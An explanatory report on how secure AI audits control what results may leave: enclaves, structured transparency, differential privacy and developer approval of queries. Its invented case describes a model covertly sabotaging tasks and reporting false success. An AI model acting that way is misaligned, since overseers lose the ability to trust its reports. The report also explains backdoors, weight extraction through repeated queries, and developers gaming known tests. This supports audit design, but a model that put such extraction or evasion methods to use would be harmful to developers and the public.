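# Output controls on AI audit results: structured transparency, differential privacy and developer review

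## What can leave a secure audit, and why developers want to limit it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a claim or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier AI auditing" for the most demanding form, in which outside experts study the model's internals, its training records and the developer's governance papers, none of which the public sees. The experts have to report something to outsiders, or the audit is of little use to anyone but the company, but what they report may reveal some of the confidential material. Output controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine what information may leave the audit.

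These controls were openly disputed in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, though it does redact confidential information.

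### What a white-box audit is

An auditor can test a model the way most people use one, by typing into a public interface and reading the replies, but with better questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access and describes its weaknesses. The auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so they will usually miss a backdoor (a behaviour that only one particular trigger sets off). A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

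White-box access lets an auditor work with the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model, and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it handles a text. The auditor can also use gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output, to guide a search for harmful inputs instead of guessing. The auditor can examine activations for signs of behaviour that don't show in the model's replies, and can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to find out whether it has a hidden dangerous ability.

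Some forms of access fall between black-box and full white-box access. Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor may run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. They also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, the highest of which, AL3, combines white-box access to the model with comprehensive information about it, including full transcripts of internal tests. In this wide sense, a "white-box audit" is one in which the auditor can examine both the model and the developer's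 records.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum that any audit needs, since it yields direct evidence of how the particular system would behave in practice. The paper also gives a simple reason why developers are reluctant to grant more access. Leaving aside the cost of computing, stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

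### Where the audit takes place

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (GPAI is general-purpose AI), prefer evaluations on the developer's own premises, where the developer keeps full control over access. They doubt that this is workable across borders, because states may see a foreign inspection as an intrusion or a cover for espionage, and they recommend voluntary visits in the meantime. Anthropic made a similar arrangement in October 2026, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

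OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to give them access to model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each evaluation. Critics considered this much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

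A restricted interface lets the auditor work remotely. The model stays on the developer's servers, which run the auditor's analysis and return a result. This scales better than office visits, but it adds ordinary security problems. Tlaie and Farrell's scenarios include phishing for an evaluator's password and an intruder who queries the interface repeatedly to reconstruct parts of the model.

The remaining option is a secure enclave, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine so that not even the machine's operator can read its memory. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, the auditor sends in the tests, and only the result comes out. Attestation lets both sides verify this without relying on the operator's word. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program inside the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Each side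 checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program both have agreed on, and only then releases its decryption keys. (In audit contracts, "formal attestation" instead means a developer's written confirmation of a fact.) Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep the inputs of a remote audit private, but in 2025 they did not know whether the technique would work for models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues point out the inconvenience of needing all parties online at the same time.

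None of these settings limits what the results reveal. An enclave that runs exactly the agreed program will still release the weights if that program prints them, and an auditor who works in the developer's office will still remember what was on the screen after leaving.

### What a result can expose

The model's weights are the most valuable thing at an audit site, and someone could obtain parts of them without copying the file. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who analyses the word probabilities a model returns can work out details of its size and architecture, and that access to activations and gradients might allow the recovery of internal parameters, possibly even weights. Preventing this mainly protects the developer, since anyone who has the weights has the product. It also protects the public, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

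Training methods also belong to the developer, and they are harder to guard. How a company filters its data, or what it rewards a model for, can fit in one sentence that an evaluator could remember. Reuters reports that the labs worry evaluators will take such knowledge to rivals. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could pass on tacit knowledge without meaning to. Auditors also take precautions. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems.

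Transcripts of a model at work can contain users' personal data. The users have an interest in keeping that data private, but they take no part when the developer and auditor agree on terms. In an August 2026 account of a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic said that the researchers never had access to raw conversations and that all raw data and computation stayed on its own servers.

The auditor also has information to protect. If the test questions leak, developers can train on them, knowingly or not, and the next audit will measure very little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit criteria protected against gaming. This interest conflicts with the developer's, which matters when designing controls. For example, a rule that shows the developer every question in advance protects the model's weights but also reveals the test.

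Audit results can also contain hazardous technical detail. Charnock and colleagues warn that a full evaluation transcript may name specific pathogens or describe a weakness in the model's safeguards. Withholding such passages benefits everyone, not only the developer, so an honest developer and an honest auditor should readily agree to cut them.

Charnock and colleagues also briefly mention reputational damage to the developer, if worrying model behaviour became public, as a risk of deeper access. Developers do not formally claim this as a ground for secrecy. In the same pilot, Anthropic limited its review rights to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information and research accuracy, and it left its partners free to publish inconvenient findings. But "confidential information" can be interpreted broadly. A person with knowledge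 of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

### An invented case

The overlap is easier to see in an example. The following one is invented.

An auditor examines 10,000 internal transcripts of an unreleased model and finds 12 in which the model covertly sabotaged its work. The auditor wants to release the count, one full transcript, a vector that marks the behaviour inside the model, and a sentence on which training reward encouraged it.

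At each step, a model represents the text it is handling as a long list of numbers, called its activations. To compute the vector, the auditor can average these lists over the passages with sabotage and subtract their average over ordinary passages. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with sabotage, though only roughly, because it is based on just twelve transcripts. Anyone who has the model can check new transcripts against this direction. They can also add such a vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour towards or away from the associated behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell list this technique among evaluators' tools under the name "steering vectors".

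| What the auditor wants to release | What it could give away | What readers lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| The count: 12 in 10,000, or 0.12% | Almost nothing technical | Any knowledge that the problem exists, and how common it is |
| One full transcript | Internal code and tools, personal data, hazardous detail, perhaps the auditor's own test | The means to judge whether "covert sabotage" is a fair description |
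| The vector | The length of the model's internal lists, which is a detail of its architecture | A check that others with access to the model could repeat |
| The sentence about the reward | Part of the training method | The cause, and a warning to other developers who use a similar reward |

The case is plausible. According to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is to test, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive for subversion and whether models have attempted it during internal use. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method for investigating incidents, which includes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

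Readers also need the transcript to check the count. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that this analysis was often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details. Readers would want to see at least one of the 12 if agents this unreliable had counted them.

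### Four points at which a control can act

Developers and auditors can apply output controls before a query runs, when a machine computes the result, when the auditor drafts the report, or after publication.

The developer reads each proposed analysis before it runs and allows or refuses it. A restricted interface can do the same automatically by accepting only certain kinds of query. This protects secrets very well, because a result that nobody has computed cannot leak, but it can also prevent the audit from finding a problem. If the developer had refused the search for sabotage, the auditor would not have obtained the figure of 12.

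A mechanism can limit the form of a result when it is computed. It can release a count but no transcripts, or add random noise to the count so that it doesn't reveal any single record. Tlaie and Farrell classify such techniques as output privacy, one of five guarantees in a framework called structured transparency. Nobody at the developer needs to read the finding before it is released, so the same rule applies to flattering and unflattering numbers. The mechanism can't handle the sentence about the reward, because that sentence is prose.

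People control that sentence at the drafting stage, when they read the report and argue over its wording. They can tell a trade secret from an embarrassing finding, which no filter on numbers can do, but those who work for the developer have a motive to treat embarrassing findings as trade secrets. The contracts differ on who makes the final decision. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing the conflict by producing two versions of the report, a summarised or redacted one for the public and a full one for the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

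Once an auditor publishes information, the developer cannot take it back, so control depends on the consequences the auditor would face. Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits, provided they do not weaken whistleblower protections. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who carries out their reviews, so even without such a clause, an auditor who hopes to be invited back may write more cautiously.

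A developer can also limit what the auditor sees, which avoids the question of what can leave the audit. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Withholding information may have the same effect on the public as redacting it, but after a redaction at least one outsider knows what is missing and may be free to say that it matters.

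In November 2026, METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems). It also quotes METR's disclosure that redactions had removed some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk. The public therefore saw the alarming conclusion without part of the evidence for it. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether output controls can protect secrets without also hiding bad news.

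## Structured transparency and its idea of output privacy

Tlaie and Farrell took the term "output privacy" from a framework that was not about AI audits. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, start from a dilemma that hospitals, banks and governments all face. Sensitive data often goes unused because anyone who receives it for a good purpose could also misuse it. "Structured transparency" is their name for the aim of allowing the good use while preventing the misuse.

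A system has structured transparency to the extent that it meets standards, set beforehand, about who should be able to know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the total without learning how anyone else voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, since it can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

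The paper came out of more than two years of research and conversation around OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data without handing it over, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then at the University of Oxford. Eric Drexler proposed the term "structured transparency". The paper also draws on "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that people care more about whether information flows appropriately than about restricting it. For example, patients want their doctors, but not their employers, to have their medical files.

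### Three kinds of information flow

Trask and colleagues sort information flows by difficulty. In a messaging flow, one party sends information to another, as when a developer confirms a training date to an auditor in an encrypted email. In a service provider flow, an outsider computes something from the owner's data and returns the result to the owner. A developer uses this kind of flow when it hires a firm to test its model and keeps the results.

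In an aggregation flow, the party doing the computing wants to learn something for itself, such as a trend across many records or a single fact hidden among them. An audit for publication is an aggregation flow, and it is the hardest kind to control because the result goes to people who don't own the data and may have interests opposed to the owner's.

### The five guarantees in one audit

The framework breaks the problem into five guarantees, all of which the invented case from the previous section can illustrate. The auditor asks how many of 10,000 internal transcripts show the model covertly sabotaging its work. The developer loads the transcripts into a secure enclave, a program there flags the sabotage, and the enclave returns the number 12.

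Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it. Here, the auditor's program processes every transcript without the auditor seeing any of them. If the program is also encrypted, the developer doesn't learn how the auditor detects sabotage, so the auditor can use the same test in the next audit.

Output privacy means that whoever receives a result cannot use it to work out the hidden inputs. A count of 12 transcripts, on its own, meets this standard fairly well, but a list of their file names might not if the names mention unreleased products.

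Input verification lets the auditor check where the inputs came from. The developer's logging system could sign each transcript when the model produces it, and the enclave could reject any file whose signature doesn't match. This would catch altered transcripts but not missing ones, so the auditor would also need something like consecutive numbering to notice if the developer had left out the worst transcripts.

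Output verification lets the auditor check the computation. The enclave's attestation can show that the agreed program, rather than a more lenient one, produced the result of 12, but not that the program uses a good definition of "covert sabotage".

Flow governance concerns who can change the arrangement. If the developer could alter the program halfway through so that it reported any count below 20 as "negligible", the other four guarantees would be worth little. Trask and colleagues require that everyone with a legitimate stake in the information be assured that the flow will keep to its intended use.

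These guarantees can conflict. The easiest way to make someone trust a result is to show them the data behind it, so the paper describes privacy as in tension with verification. The paper's case for optimism rests largely on cryptographic tools that can prove one fact about a file without revealing the rest.

### How an answer can leak what the enclave hides

Input privacy and output privacy sound like two names for one thing, but an audit can have either without the other.

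Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce a new list, *y* = *Wx*. Suppose a developer puts the weights in an enclave and lets the auditor choose *x* and read *y* to study the model's internals. If the auditor sends a list with a 1 in the first place and 0 everywhere else, *y* is the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second place returns the second column. If the list has 4,096 places, the auditor can copy the whole table with 4,096 queries.

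Every answer was correct, and input privacy held throughout because nobody read the enclave's memory. Output privacy still failed completely. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency*, an explainer based on the framework, states that input privacy covers a computation's inputs and intermediate steps but not its output, so reconstructing the inputs from the output doesn't violate it.

The same explainer shows how two harmless answers can together reveal private information. A class of 1,000 students has an average age of 27. Without one particular student, the average is 26.98. Anyone who knows both averages can calculate the two total ages and subtract to find that the student is about 47. (The explainer gives 20, an arithmetic error.) An auditor could similarly work out how many sabotage cases are in one employee's transcripts by asking for the number across all employees' transcripts, and then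 for the number without that employee's.

The opposite case is an auditor who reads every transcript at the developer's office and publishes only the figure "about one in a thousand". Output privacy holds because readers can't reconstruct the transcripts from that figure, but the developer has no input privacy from the auditor. An audit therefore involves two flows of information, one from the developer to the auditor and one from the auditor to the public, and a rule that suits one may be wrong for the other.

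A model's ordinary replies can also reveal its training data. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* (2025) applies the two kinds of privacy to AI systems and points to research in which attackers made models reproduce passages of their training text, or worked out whether a given person's data had been used in training. An auditor without access to the training data could still publish some of it by quoting the model.

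### The copy, bundling and recursive oversight problems

Trask and colleagues trace most difficulties with sharing information to three problems, all of which arise in an audit report.

The copy problem is that people who share information lose control over how it is used. The recipient may be sued for misusing it, but nothing technical prevents the misuse. If the auditor's report explains which training reward encouraged the sabotage, a rival can use that information as soon as the report is published. The authors think that no tool can fully solve this problem, and that arguably none should.

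The bundling problem is that one piece of information often can't be shared without revealing others. A bouncer needs to know only that a customer is old enough, but a driver's licence also shows a name and address. Cutting out the date of birth doesn't help, because nobody would trust the scrap. A sabotage transcript has the same problem. The incriminating passage may be three lines long, while the surrounding pages contain internal code and the instructions the model had received. If the developer removes those pages, readers can't tell whether the model disobeyed its instructions or followed them.

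The usual remedy is to let a trusted third party look at everything and report the relevant part. This creates the recursive oversight problem. The overseer now knows more than any other outsider and could misuse that knowledge, so someone has to watch the overseer. Labs worry that an evaluator might leave for a competitor. Readers of a redacted report have a similar worry, since they must trust an auditor whose evidence they can't see.

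Three of the framework's five authors, with Tantum Collins, added a fourth problem, the edit problem, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023). Whoever stores information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell. For example, a developer could give the auditor a safer version of the model than the one it sells. The paper proposes a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic proof that a customer's answers come from the version that passed. It also describes how Twitter filled with screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaving, some of them faked, which obscured the real faults. A leaked transcript without proof of origin may have the same effect.

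### What the tools for output privacy can do

The 2020 paper covers the technical side of output privacy only briefly. It describes two older methods: removing sensitive details, and threatening legal or other reprisals against anyone who reverse-engineers the inputs. Removal is hard when sensitive and useful information are tightly bundled. The paper gives the example of an MRI scan, where it is difficult to delete personal details without spoiling what a cancer researcher needs. Removal may also fail later, when someone combines the data with another source. Netflix once released film ratings without user names, and researchers at the University of Texas identified some of the users by comparing the ratings with those on IMDb, a public film site.

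The authors favour differential privacy, a newer method that adds random noise to results to strictly limit what anyone can infer about a single record. They consider it most useful for statistics in aggregation flows.

Differential privacy protects individual records, such as one user's conversation, but not the training methods a developer also wants to keep private. If a reward that encouraged sabotage shaped all 10,000 transcripts in an audit, the pattern stays visible even when the contribution of any one transcript is hidden. Noise can't protect prose either, so the framework still leaves developers and auditors to rely on the older methods of redaction and the threat of penalties for the written part of an audit report.

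Bluemke and colleagues are more hopeful about access to models. They suggest that a developer could let researchers run specified computations, use output privacy techniques to stop them from rebuilding the model, and let them verify which version they tested and that nobody altered the test code. They say that a controlled interface solves the copy and bundling problems because researchers get what they need for the evaluation without getting the weights. The example of *y* = *Wx* shows that keeping the weights private depends heavily on which queries the interface accepts.

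### Do auditors need answers or data?

In April 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* states the framework's central claim about audits: "What auditors really want is access to answers, not data." On this view, auditors want to know whether a system is biased or harmful, not to see billions of data points, and privacy-enhancing tools can give them only that answer.

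In *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Trask (2023) made the fullest case for structured transparency, arguing that an outside researcher can now get an answer to almost any statistical question about an internal AI system without seeing the system or its data. Developers could then decide whether the question deserves an answer instead of whether they trust the researcher. His example was whether an AI system correlates with mental health problems among its users. The company holds the usage data, health authorities hold the medical data, and neither will give its data to the other. A joint computation on both datasets could answer the question, which reading files at the company's headquarters could not.

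The claim is strong when the auditor knows the question in advance. An auditor measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests, or checking whether last year's fault has returned, gains little from reading raw files. An auditor who never sees a secret can't pass it to a rival, which removes one reason for barring evaluators from working at two labs. OpenMined also expects approval to be simpler and more auditors to take part, including some whom no developer would allow on site.

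The claim is much weaker for exploratory work. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), GovAI's answer to the same NTIA request, divides evaluations into three types. Benchmarking runs a model through defined tests. In elicitation, the auditor tries to provoke a known kind of harmful behaviour. Exploration is used when the auditor doesn't yet know what harmful behaviour to look for.

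In the invented case, the auditor might have planned to count open refusals. While reading a few hundred transcripts, they noticed that the model accepted a task, wrote code that would fail, and reported success. Only then could they ask about covert sabotage. They also had to read the doubtful cases to decide whether careless mistakes count. An auditor who received only answers to their questions would have counted the refusals accurately without learning that the model sabotaged its work.

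An auditor can explore in small steps up to a point, asking a broad question and using the answer to form a narrower one. But each answer reveals a little more, as the two class averages did, and the auditor still has to suspect something before asking about it. An AI system inside the enclave could read the transcripts and describe anything strange, but its description would be prose and could contain the secrets that the enclave is meant to protect. The errors that AI agents made in the Hugging Face investigation are also a reason not to rely on such a reader alone.

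Trask concedes that differential privacy works poorly when a platform has very few users, because noise that hides each person also hides the group. He considers this a minor difficulty, since influential systems have many users. But audits of frontier models often look for rare events, and 12 transcripts in 10,000 are a very small group however many users the model has. One such case may also matter more than the average. Trask makes another exception for extreme harm to individuals, which is the kind of case an auditor would most want to read in full.

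NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) concluded, more moderately than OpenMined, that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Access to inputs and outputs may be enough to study unlawful discrimination. For misuse of advanced models, NTIA quoted the Alignment Research Center's argument that auditors need the access a thief would have after stealing the model. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023) also asked that qualified auditors have access to models and systems.

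OpenMined has sometimes claimed more than this evidence supports. A case study of its PySyft software on the UK government's website, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. That may be true for statistical questions about a dataset, but it doesn't follow for an auditor who needs to read a model's reasoning to find out what went wrong. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditor had and what methods they used, so a report based on answers alone should make that clear.

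### Who decides what the flow should be

Trask and colleagues separate ends, meaning which information should reach whom, from means, meaning how to enforce that choice. They write that communities with different values will disagree about the ends, so apart from a short discussion of earlier work, they deal only with the means.

The definition measures a system against standards set beforehand, so an audit could satisfy it while hiding every serious fault. For example, if the developer got a rule agreed at the start that no result about sabotage leaves the enclave, the enclave would enforce that rule as reliably as a better one.

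The structured transparency paper acknowledges that its tools can be misused. It gives the hypothetical example of someone who analyses people's online activity under perfect encryption and differential privacy, then uses the results to manipulate them. Every privacy guarantee holds, but the people are still worse off. The paper calls the tools "morally agnostic" and says that one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal, since those who design it may want something different from those it affects.

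The main dispute in AI audits is over what should be kept private, so better encryption would not have settled the argument over publication between the labs and their evaluators in autumn 2026. Both sides can agree that trade secrets should stay confidential and still disagree about whether the sentence on the training reward is a trade secret or the most important finding in the report.

Flow governance is the part of the framework closest to this dispute, but it too can enforce very different arrangements. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* describes three forms: one party controls the flow alone, all parties must agree, or a set share of them is enough. If the developer and the auditor each hold a key and every release needs both, the developer has a veto. If a regulator holds a third key and any two are enough, the auditor and regulator can release the count of 12 over the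 developer's objection. The cryptography works equally well in both cases and provides no basis for choosing between them.

Bluemke and colleagues suggest sharing control over the choice with funders or with groups that protect vulnerable people. Thornton and colleagues go further and say that AI companies should not have exclusive control over an audit's scope, the auditor's access or the publication of results, and that a third party should take part in these decisions. Their comment also recommends structured transparency, which is compatible with shared control, but a developer can adopt the tools without giving up any control.

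Asking whether a particular question should be answered, as Trask prefers, therefore moves the dispute to an earlier stage without ending it. His Senate statement lists public relations among companies' "legitimate" concerns about outside access. If that concern also counts when a company decides which questions to allow, the company could refuse the question about sabotage because the answer would look bad. The public would learn of the refusal only if the auditor were free to disclose it.

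## Approving each question before it runs

To decide question by question what an auditor may learn, a developer has to read each question in advance and make sure that only approved questions run. OpenMined built PySyft, an open-source Python library, for this purpose. Beers and Toner (2025) describe its basic workflow in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. A researcher proposes a question remotely, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the owner's systems.

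### How PySyft handles a question

Suppose that the auditor in the invented sabotage case works remotely and the 10,000 internal transcripts stay with the developer. The steps would be as follows:

1. The developer loads the transcripts onto its own server, along with a mock version. The mock transcripts have the same structure as the real ones, but their contents are made up.
2. The auditor studies the mock transcripts, writes a program that counts cases of covert sabotage, and tests it on them.
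3. The auditor submits the program to the developer.
4. The developer reads the program and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes.
5. The server runs the approved program on the real transcripts and returns the answer, 12, to the auditor.

OpenMined calls this "remote data science", because the code travels to the data and only the results travel back.

The developer's reviewer mainly has to work out what the program will return. A small change in the code can turn a harmless answer into a leak. A program that ends with `return len(flagged)` gives the auditor the number of flagged transcripts, while one that ends with `return flagged` gives them the transcripts themselves. A reviewer's mistake could do serious harm, since PySyft up to version 0.9.5 ran approved code without proper isolation, according to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026).

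Mock data also makes the auditor's job harder, because they have to guess what real sabotage looks like. If the model hides its failed tests in a way that no mock transcript shows, the program will miss those cases. The auditor will then receive a low count and have no reason to doubt it.

### Deployments in which the owner decided alone

In 2023 OpenMined tried this workflow with Dailymotion, a French video platform. The trial was part of a project by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed to combat extremist content online after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion uploaded a dataset linking each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. Outside researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos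 and submitted their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers concluded that the algorithm does not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

The researchers never saw the data, so neither side needed an extensive legal review. But only Dailymotion could refuse the question, and the answer was favourable to it. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond when it expects an unfavourable answer.

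EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, and OpenMined then applied the method to a language model's training data. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents, some from a non-public dataset rich in sensitive biological information. The evaluator wanted to know whether the data covered three biological agents: the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. These were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The submitted program searched by keyword and ranked a document higher if it often used a term that was rare in the other documents.

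The search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and then gave the evaluator only a summary. It therefore had two chances to refuse, first when it read the code and again when it saw the results.

A summary of search results can be misleading if the search is inaccurate. For "subtilis", the search found 79% of the relevant documents, and the same share of what it flagged was relevant. For "RSV", it found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of what it flagged was relevant. An auditor who knew only the number of documents flagged for RSV would have overestimated the number of relevant ones more than fivefold. This error could be calculated because the dangerous documents were known in advance, which they would not be in a real audit. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure the accuracy of their methods before running them on hidden data. It also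 suggested that a developer might release a few sample documents so that the evaluator could see what the search was getting wrong.

### Approval by both sides

In the basic workflow, the auditor has to trust that the owner's server ran the approved code on the promised data, a problem that EleutherAI left for future work. The owner also reads the auditor's code, so any test questions in it are no longer secret. Running the evaluation in a secure enclave can solve both problems.

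The standard illustration is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes in both balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything else. They send their balances only after an enclave proves to both of them that it is running this program. In an audit, the secret inputs are the developer's model and the auditor's test.

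In 2024 OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each organisation keeps its secret asset on its own server and shows the other a mock version. A researcher from either side writes the evaluation code and submits it with policies on its inputs, its outputs and when it may run. Both organisations review the code and policies, check the enclave's attestation and sign. The model and the test questions are then encrypted and sent to the enclave. The enclave sends the result only to the recipients both sides agreed on, then deletes what is left and shuts down.

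When the recipient is agreed in advance, the developer has to decide whether to share the result before seeing it. EleutherAI could look at the flagged documents before choosing what to release. In the enclave trial, the result went only to the researcher who had started the run, so a developer could not have approved the question and then withheld a disappointing answer. This helps the auditor, but it also gives a nervous developer more reason to refuse at the outset.

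The trial put no real secrets at risk. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio for the institute's confidential questions. Either organisation could refuse any computation. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its dataset. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit.

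Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation in the trial took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. The participants' own account, which Beers and Toner cite, is consistent with that limit but more informative. It gives 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, approving and running the computation, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the evaluation and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. The participants spent the remaining time, almost 27 minutes, agreeing on a test with five rows of public data.

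Some participants also found the technical detail hard to follow. They asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it. Such an icon would speed up approval, but approvers would then rely on its designer to have checked the right things.

### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and two outside evaluators used the method on real secrets. They evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google had made generally available a year earlier. One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, who was first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests by the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions to try to elicit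 content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), calls the evaluation "double-blind" because the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the model's responses either. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on behalf of Google DeepMind that the aim was to prevent benchmark contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions. Evaluators had previously relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log their questions.

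Both parties had to approve the code, so either could refuse. The party that launches the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special power. A developer that launched the enclave could stop an evaluation, but not in response to a bad result if only the auditor can see the results.

#### Approving code that the other side cannot read

The parties to such an evaluation may also want to hide some of their code. A developer's inference code, which runs a prompt through the model to produce an answer, can contain trade secrets, and so can an evaluator's grading code. But if each party approves code it can't read, the developer's hidden code might copy the test questions out of the enclave.

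*Double Blind Evals* solves this by breaking programs down into operations too basic to be secret, such as adding two tables of numbers, which every machine learning library can do. A party may then redact part of its code if that part uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks this when the party submits the code. An evaluator can therefore approve the redacted code without reading it, knowing that it can't send the questions out.

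The evaluator's hidden code needs a stricter list. Multiplication doesn't send anything over a network, but its results can reveal the weights, as the *y* = *Wx* example showed. Trask and colleagues therefore also exclude operations that would leak the model owner's intellectual property. This rule is harder to check than a ban on network access, because whether multiplication leaks anything depends on what the code multiplies and who sees the result.

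#### Where the pilot fell short of the design

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, which summarises the technical report and AVERI's own account of the pilot, running Gemini entirely on open-source components was too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary code remained. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", according to the technical report. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it had to trust Google more than the design intended.

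An enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are not colluding against the user. In this pilot, the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google, but Google was also the cloud provider, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the verification services, and neither owned the model or the test.

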